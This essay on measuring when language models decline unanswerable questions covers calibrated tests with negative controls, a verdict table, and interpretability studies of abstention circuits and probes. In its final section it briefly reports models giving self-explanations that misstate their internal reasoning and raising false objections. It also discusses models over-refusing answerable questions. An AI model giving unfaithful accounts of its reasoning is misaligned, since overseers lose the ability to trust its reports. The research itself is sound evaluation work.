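An ordinary test uses y ÷ s, which assumes no bias at all.

In an abstention test, the controls could be several dozen edits that leave the evidence intact, such as swapping a surname, adding a daughter, moving a sentence or replacing an irrelevant detail. Suppose these edits raise abstention by 6 points on average, with a spread of 4, and deleting the evidence raises it by 14 points, with a standard error of 3.

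ordinary test: 14 ÷ 3 = 4.7

calibrated test: (14 − 6) ÷ √(4² + 3²) = 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6

The 14-point rise has a calibrated p-value of about 0.11, although the ordinary test makes it look overwhelming. A rise of that size would therefore not be very surprising from an edit that removed nothing important. An evidence effect of 74 points with the same standard error would still have a calibrated z-score of 13.6, so calibration matters mainly for weak effects.

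The spread of 4 is the spread of the true biases. The raw estimates vary more because each has sampling error. If each control had a standard error of 3, their raw spread would be about 5, and using 5 in the formula would count the sampling error twice.

OHDSI recommends 50 to 100 controls. Each needs some potential for bias, but it does not have to share the exact bias structure of the main comparison, which OHDSI considers unknowable. The last digit of a patient's social security number, for example, is useless as a control because it is random. Changing a full stop to a semicolon would probably be just as uninformative in an abstention test, and using fifty such edits would make the spread look misleadingly small.

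### Objections to calibration

Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen challenged the method in *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* (2016). They mainly objected that it depends on the biases being normally distributed, with a mean and variance that the controls estimate correctly. In their simulations, mild violations of these assumptions made the calibrated test too strict, and extreme ones made it too lenient. Calibration could also greatly increase the number of real effects that researchers miss. They considered routine use premature and preferred to report random error and systematic error separately.

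They simulated a newly marketed drug whose controls are all older drugs. Doctors may prescribe the new drug to different patients, so the controls could be heavily biased while the main comparison is not. An abstention test could have the same problem. If every control edit introduces an odd name, and odd names raise abstention by 6 points, the calibration will subtract 6 points from an evidence effect measured only with familiar names.

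In *Robust empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*, Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues replied that the simulations were unrealistic. The simulated controls had an average odds ratio of 3 and varied little, and no sensible researcher would continue an analysis after seeing that. Real controls vary much more, so their distribution is more likely to include the bias in the main result.

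They also recommend leaving out each control in turn, calibrating it against the others, and counting how many are still significant. In the original work, the count fell from 17 to 2 of the 34 liver controls. For the 46 bleeding controls, it fell from 33 to 5 in one version of the study and to 3 in another. Schuemie and colleagues acknowledge that this shows only that the controls are interchangeable with one another. They have no evidence that the main comparison belongs to the same group, which was the point in dispute.

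The two sides mostly agree on the facts about missed effects. Schuemie and colleagues describe a crude comparison of two painkillers in which no odds ratio between 0.6 and 2.1 could reach significance, however large the sample. They blame the biased design and say researchers should improve it. In the abstention example, the equivalent limit is 6 + 1.96 × 4, or about 14 points. Researchers could lower this limit by matching the edits better, but not by adding items.

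Later simulations support part of each position. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* found that with an unmeasured confounder, only 31% of ordinary 95% intervals contained the true effect. Calibration raised this to between 79% and 91% with suitable controls, but only to 36% with unsuitable ones. Zhang (2025), in *The Fine Art of Tolerance*, proposes a version of calibration meant to work even when some controls are invalid.

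The objection about normal distributions is serious for abstention tests. Abstention rates cannot go below zero, so if a model declines 4% of answerable questions, an edit can lower the rate by at most 4 points but raise it by up to 96. Most harmless edits might do nothing while a few have a very large effect. A plot of every control effect next to the evidence effect would show this pattern, and is also closer to the separate reporting that Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen prefer. The calibrated test is a useful addition when the plot looks roughly symmetrical.

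### Why not subtract the control?

Calibration subtracts the control effect from the main one and also allows for the fact that the bias of any particular edit may be well above or below the average. Subtraction alone ignores this variation. In the example above, it leaves an evidence effect of 14 − 6 = 8 points, which looks significant because it is 2.7 times the standard error of 3.

With one control, subtracting its result from the main result removes the bias only if the bias is equally large in both comparisons. Penning de Vries and Groenwold call this assumption restrictive and probably unrealistic. For example, the odd name "brastovexin" alone might make a model refuse to count the drug's letters 1 percentage point more often than for "paracetamol", but refuse to state its dose 40 points more often. Subtracting 1 point would leave 39 points of bias.

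In the two-by-two design, subtracting the exposure control's effect (*b* − *a*) from the usual contrast (*d* − *a*) leaves *d* − *b*, the evidence effect for invented names. This difference also measures the evidence effect for familiar names only if the interaction is zero. For model 4 in the earlier example, the subtraction gives 80 points, although the evidence effect for familiar names was only 2 points.

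Some methods in epidemiology correct for bias without requiring equal biases, but they need other assumptions. In the control outcome calibration approach, a researcher tries different sizes for the effect. Suppose the researcher guesses that smoking in pregnancy lowers birth weight by 200 grams, and adds 200 grams to the weight of every smoker's baby. If the guess is right, the adjusted weights are what the babies would have weighed without smoking. Among babies with the same adjusted weight, a control outcome should then have no association with smoking, so the researcher looks for the guess that makes the association disappear.

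This works only if the adjusted weight captures every hidden factor that links smoking to the control outcome. The standard version also assumes that smoking has the same effect on every baby, though Penning de Vries and Groenwold show that this assumption is unnecessary when the exposure and the outcome are both yes-or-no variables. Random errors in the recorded outcome can also bias the result.

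The double-negative-control approach uses both a control exposure and a control outcome. The same hidden cause must affect both, and neither may have any other link to the relation under study. The approach also requires a mathematical function, called a confounding bridge, that translates the hidden cause's influence on the control outcome into its influence on the main outcome. Analysts use the control exposure to find this function. The controls must also vary enough. When the variables are categorical, a hidden cause with three levels needs controls with at least three levels each.

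For someone who writes the test items, filling all four cells is easier and safer than using either correction. The corrections might be useful for logs of real conversations, where nobody controlled which questions came with the right documents.

### A decision rule

The rule below is for supplied-text questions with one wording, which the tester names in advance. An evidence or cue effect is large if it exceeds 30 points, a cue effect is negligible if it lies within 5 points of zero, and false abstention is high if *a* exceeds 20%. An estimate meets one of these conditions only if its whole 90% interval does. The thresholds are only examples, and a developer of medical software might well require an evidence effect of 80 points.

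Before looking at any verdict, the tester confirms that

- partial-input baselines found no important give-away cue;
- people have checked the judge in all four cells, and the rates allow for its errors;
- at least one other model, or a group of people, shows a large evidence effect on the same items.

If any of these fails, the verdict is "undecided". Otherwise it comes from the table.

| Evidence effects | Cue effects | Verdict |
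|---|---|---|
| Both large | Both negligible | Evidence-sensitive |
| Both large | At least one beyond 5 points | Evidence-sensitive, with a cue effect |
| At least one below 30 points | At least one large, in either direction | Cue-driven |
| Both between −30 and 30 points | Both between −30 and 30 points | Generally cautious if *a* is above 20%; answers too readily if *a* is below 20% |
| Any other pattern, or an interval that crosses a threshold | Any other pattern, or an interval that crosses a threshold | Undecided |

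"Answers too readily" is a fair description because such a model must be answering more than half of the unanswerable questions about familiar things.

Models 2, 3 and 4 in the earlier invented example are all cue-driven, but models 3 and 4 behave very differently, so the tester should report all four rates and the interaction beside the verdict. A model that declines 60% of everything is generally cautious.

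The verdict for model 1 is "undecided". Its rates of 4%, 6%, 78% and 84% look excellent, and both evidence effects are above 70 points, but the invented name raises abstention by 6 points when the evidence is missing. With 400 pairs and 20% disagreement, the interval for that increase runs from 2.3 to 9.7 points, which includes the margin of 5. A margin of 10 might have been a reasonable choice at the start, but once the results are in, it is better to report the verdict and run a larger test with new items than to widen the margin.

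The verdict covers why a model abstains, but not whether it abstains too often. A model that declines 50% of answerable questions and 95% of unanswerable ones, regardless of the name, would count as evidence-sensitive but still frustrate its users. Reports should therefore always give the false abstention rate next to the verdict.

The "Evidence-sensitive" verdict needs no correction for multiple tests because all four of its conditions must hold. Where the table says "at least one", the model has two chances to meet the condition by luck, so the tester should use 95% intervals. Testing many models also increases the chance of error. *Knowledge After Collapse* applies Holm's correction, a standard adjustment for multiple tests, within groups of hypotheses specified in advance.

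### What to report

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 AI benchmarks and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found that none had a numerical margin stated in advance.

The checklist combines the recommendations of Bean and colleagues with the epidemiological guidance of Bots and colleagues, adapted to abstention.

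| Report | Based on |
|---|---|
| The exact claim, what it leaves out, and a separate result for each part of it | Bean and colleagues |
| The suspected cue, the direction of its expected effect, and why the control should share it | Bots and colleagues |
| The margin, what counts as a null result and how each result will be interpreted, all with a date before the test | Bots and colleagues |
| The number of families and names, and the power of the control comparison | Both |
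| An interval for every main estimate | Bean and colleagues |
| The effect of the reply format, and the judge's accuracy in each cell | Bean and colleagues |
| Any sign that the model has seen the items in training | Bean and colleagues |
| Whether the model's errors go along with length, subject or another cue | Bean and colleagues |
| Calibrated or corrected results next to the originals | Bots and colleagues |
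| Any items or data dropped because of a control result | Bots and colleagues |

It also helps to release the result for every item, as Singh asks, so that readers can apply a different margin, and to state whether the model reasoned before it answered, as Kaplan asks. In Kaplan's experiments, a small model trained on harmful medical advice gave answers that looked almost unchanged with reasoning on but were clearly worse with it off. A conclusion about abstention may likewise hold in only one of the two settings.

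## Whether a model's internal signals reveal its reason

When a model makes up a time for Mr Hale's dose, the abstention rates don't show why. The model's internal activity may have contained no sign that the time was missing, or it may have contained a clear sign that had too little influence on the reply. Researchers have to look inside the model to tell which happened. Only the developers can do this for most leading models, so most published work uses small open ones.

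A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. For example, researchers can record the activations just before the model replies to several hundred answerable and unanswerable questions, then train a probe to tell the two kinds apart. If the probe works on new questions, the activations contain something correlated with answerability. In an intervention, researchers change the activations while the model is running to see whether the reply changes too.

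### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for activity in Google's Gemma 2 models that distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

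They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that approximates the activations as a sum of a few "features" chosen from a list of many thousands. For each feature, they calculated

separation = (share of unknown names that activate it) − (share of known names that activate it)

and picked the feature whose lowest separation across the four kinds of name was the highest. They found a feature for known names in the same way, with the subtraction reversed.

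| Activates the known-name feature | Activates the unknown-name feature |
|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | Michael Joordan |
| LeBron James | Wilson Brown |
| *12 Angry Men* | *20 Angry Men* |
| "Yellow Submarine" | "Turquoise Submarine" |

"Wilson Brown" is made of ordinary names, so the unknown-name feature responds to more than strange spelling.

To test whether the features affect replies, the researchers asked the smaller model's chat version 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined nearly all of them. When they altered the model's weights so that nothing could activate that feature, it declined far fewer. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one case the model made up facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma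 model and in Llama 3.1 8B. To strengthen a feature, the researchers added activity about twice as large as the model's own activations at that point in the model, so the features may normally affect replies less than they did in this experiment.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model. The model declines to answer by default. One group of features leads it to reply that it has too little information, and features for familiar names suppress that group. The model therefore says which sport Michael Jordan plays but declines to answer the same question about "Michael Batkin", an unknown name. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, the model quite consistently replied that Batkin plays chess.

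The mechanism can fail without any interference when the model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. When Anthropic's researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the familiar-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The question about pedestrians on Tower Bridge tests for the same failure using only the model's answers.

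These experiments make it more plausible that a real model could behave like model 2 or model 3 in the earlier invented examples. But they don't separate the effect of an unfamiliar name from that of missing evidence, because Ferrando and colleagues defined known names by the facts the model could recall. The two therefore varied together, as they do in an ordinary invented-name test. A more informative test would put Wilson Brown's date of birth in the prompt and ask for it. If strengthening the unknown-name feature still made the model decline, the feature would be overriding evidence in the prompt.

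### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, published in September, studied the choice between answering and declining more directly. Before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a score. They defined a margin:

margin = (highest score of any token that begins an answer) − (highest score of any token that begins an abstention)

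Their list of abstention tokens has 17 entries, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unclear", and every other token counts as the start of an answer. A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering. The margin's sign matched what the model did in its full reply 97.6% of the time.

They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: KUQ, whose unanswerable questions have no known answer; SQuAD 2.0; and MuSiQue, whose unanswerable questions lack one of the documents needed for a chain of reasoning. The margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUC of 0.811, ranging from 0.640 to 0.913. Yet the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

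The researchers attached an adjustable dial to each component of each model to find which ones were responsible. They tuned the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then pushed all the dials towards fully on or fully off. The components whose dials resisted the push made up the circuit, typically about 5% of the model. Components that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers, and those that promote abstention in later ones. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models often answer unanswerable questions, despite containing a signal that they are unanswerable, because the later correction is too weak.

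The intervention results are more complicated. The researchers multiplied the output of some components by up to three, and the table shows the effects. The rates are calculated from the errors they report.

| Components strengthened | Leaned towards declining answerable questions | Leaned towards declining unanswerable questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 70.4% | 38.4 points |
| Those that promote answering | 21.0% | 58.2% | 37.2 points |
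| Those that promote abstention | 41.5% | 80.3% | 38.8 points |

The gap hardly changed. Strengthening either group changed how cautious the models were about everything, much as a sterner warning in the prompt might, but did not make them better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

Removing the components identified as promoting answering unexpectedly led to more answers. 31.7% of decisions switched from declining to answering, and only 3.4% switched the other way. The AUC also fell by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.069 when the researchers removed the same number of random components. These components clearly matter for distinguishing the questions, but "promotes answering" is a poor description of what they do.

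The circuit contains information that the models don't use. A small network trained on its activity classified 81.4% of questions correctly, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin, and cut false abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. It also beat the margin on two datasets it hadn't been trained on.

It is less certain that this information is about missing evidence. The wording of KUQ's questions largely shows which ones are answerable, and SQuAD 2.0 has weaker cues. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their findings need more testing against explanations based on wording.

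### Confidence is not answerability

A model can be unsure of an answer because it doesn't know the fact or because the question has no answer. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (July 2026), Wagner tested whether the same signal reveals both reasons, using five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Wagner measured a model's confidence in an answer from the probabilities it assigned to its own words, and used simple classifiers to predict, from either the confidence or the activations, whether the answer was correct and whether the question was answerable.

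The questions came from SelfAware and from CREPE, a set of Reddit questions, some of which rest on a false premise. The figures are AUCs, with the range across models.

| What the classifier sees | Is the answer correct? (SelfAware) | Is the question answerable? (SelfAware) | Is the premise sound? (CREPE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer's confidence | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| The model's activations | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
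| Only the words of the question | Not tested | 0.87 | 0.59 |

The models' confidence predicted fairly well whether an answer was correct, but poorly whether the question had an answer. The models were about as confident when answering unanswerable questions as when answering answerable ones incorrectly. If a developer makes a model abstain whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, the model will therefore still answer many unanswerable questions, unless the threshold is so high that it also suppresses many correct answers.

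In the last row, the probes reached an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 on SelfAware, but a classifier given only the words of the question reached 0.87, so the probes' high AUC alone doesn't prove that the models represent answerability. In CREPE, where both kinds of question come from the same forum and period, the word-based classifier reached only 0.59 and the probes about 0.7. Wagner concludes that most of the near-perfect separation on SelfAware was specific to that benchmark. The probes' remaining advantage over the word-based classifier suggests that the activations contain some further information, though a stronger text classifier might narrow the difference.

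Invented names gave a misleading result here too. When Wagner asked Gemma 2 2B ordinary factual questions about real and made-up countries, confidence alone separated them with an AUC of 0.90. Confidence is close to useless for detecting false premises, but someone who had tested only invented names would have concluded that it is an excellent guide to answerability.

Wagner also ran a better-controlled test that kept the form of the question fixed and used only real countries, some of them too obscure for the model to answer reliably. On 30 sets of questions about capitals, chosen so that a measure of the countries' prominence could not predict the label, an internal signal still predicted it with an AUC of 0.96. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and prominence is only a rough measure of how familiar a name is to a model.

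### Applying the four conditions to a probe

A probe trained on *a* and *d*, the two kinds of item in an ordinary invented-name test, could learn to detect either missing evidence or an odd name, and it would score perfectly either way. Testing the probe on *b* and *c* would show which of the two it detects.

| Item | Probe that detects missing evidence | Probe that detects odd names |
|---|---|---|
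| *a*: evidence present, familiar name | Answerable | Answerable |
| *b*: evidence present, invented name | Answerable | Unanswerable |
| *c*: evidence missing, familiar name | Unanswerable | Answerable |
| *d*: evidence missing, invented name | Unanswerable | Unanswerable |

The researcher can calculate how often the probe rates a random *c* item as less answerable than a random *b* item. The result should be near 100% for a probe that detects missing evidence and near 0% for one that detects odd names. A result near 50% would suggest that the probe detects a mixture of the two, or neither. The test items must come from new families, with names that weren't in the probe's training data.

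*Structured but Silent* (2026) reports a similar test of probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for. On ordinary requests, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B was right 94% of the time. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, it was right 60% of the time, compared with 39% for a classifier that counted words. The probe had apparently learned something beyond the wording but also relied on the wording, and the test on ordinary requests could not have shown how much it relied on each.

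A researcher could also train a new probe on all four conditions, so that the name no longer predicts the label. This tests whether the activations contain any information about missing evidence. But the probe might pick up information that the model never uses, and it could succeed by recognising the filler sentences. The researcher can remove that shortcut by asking two questions about each passage, one that the passage answers and one that it doesn't, as in the audit for give-away cues.

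Testing a probe on other datasets is a weaker check, but it often exposes problems. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Gemma 2's activations for SQuAD 2.0, and the probes were right 85% to 90% of the time on that dataset. They did badly on short texts that mentioned either a celebrity, such as Gerard Butler, or an unknown person called Tania Scott, and then asked for the person's age. Whatever the probes had learned about passages that lack the answer was little help in detecting when the model doesn't know it. Some sparse-autoencoder features transferred better than others, but there was no reliable way to pick them in advance.

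*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* had more success with a simpler signal, a direction in activation space found by subtracting the average activations for answerable questions from those for unanswerable ones. On a new dataset, the share of unanswerable questions detected fell by an average of 30.2% for a trained classifier but only 7.4% for the direction. This makes it less likely that the direction depends on cues specific to one dataset, though several datasets can share a cue.

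### What an intervention leaves open

An intervention can show that an internal signal affects abstention without showing what triggers the signal. Similarly, cutting the wire to a fire bell stops it ringing, whether the wire leads to a smoke detector or to a button on the wall.

In the study of directions, for example, adding the direction to the activations strongly enough made the models abstain 96% of the time, while removing it led them to answer even without sufficient evidence. But the researchers had picked that direction from many candidates because adding it made the word "unanswerable" more likely, so it was bound to affect abstention to some degree. A general caution signal could have had the same effect. The evidence that the direction is related to answerability comes from its success as a classifier.

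Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tried to disprove claims that certain features represent reasoning. They inserted a few words that often accompany reasoning into text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the model and dataset, this activated 45% to 90% of the features. For the rest, they had a language model write counterexamples, including paraphrases that kept the reasoning but no longer activated the feature. None of the features passed every test. They point out that strengthening a feature for the word "wait" could change how a model writes even if the feature doesn't represent reasoning.

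The method suits abstention features well. Ferrando and colleagues found one in an older Gemma model that helped predict wrong answers, with an AUC of 0.73. The texts that activated it most strongly included reports that the cause of a fire was still under investigation and that a patient's condition "was not disclosed". The feature might represent missing information in general, or only phrases of this kind. To find out, a tester could add "the daughter's name was not disclosed" to a passage that gives the time of Mr Hale's dose. If the feature activates even though the question is still answerable, it is responding to the phrase.

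The four conditions can also provide a negative control for an intervention. The researcher runs the model on *a* but replaces some of its activations with those from *c*, which differs from *a* only in the evidence. The control is the same swap with activations from *b*, which differs from *a* only in the name. If the model declines after the first swap but not after the second, the copied activity depends on the evidence and not on the name. That activity might still represent the decision to decline rather than the information that led to it, so the researcher should try the swap at several layers, including early ones.

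### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

A model's explanation of why it declined may not match what happened inside it, though asking is much easier than examining its internal signals. Models learn to explain themselves largely from explanations that people have written. When Anthropic asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, as taught in school, but its internal activity showed two parallel calculations, one estimating the sum and the other working out the last digit. On a harder problem with a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from the hint and presented the result as ordinary reasoning.

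Asking a model to look for faults in a question can also make it give false reasons. Wagner told Llama 3.1 8B to point out any false assumption instead of answering. It objected to 74% of the questions with false premises but also to 57% of the sound ones, claiming in one case that the antibiotic ointment Neosporin is not an antibiotic. When Wagner used a probe on the model's activations to choose which 35% of the questions got this instruction, the model objected to 42% of the questions with false premises and only 14% of the sound ones. The activations therefore held information that the model's objections did not reflect.

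A tester can check some stated reasons against the items. "The passage doesn't give the time" is false for *a* and *b*, because the passage gives it. If a model gives this reason often for brastovexin and rarely for paracetamol, the name is a more likely cause of the abstention than the stated reason.
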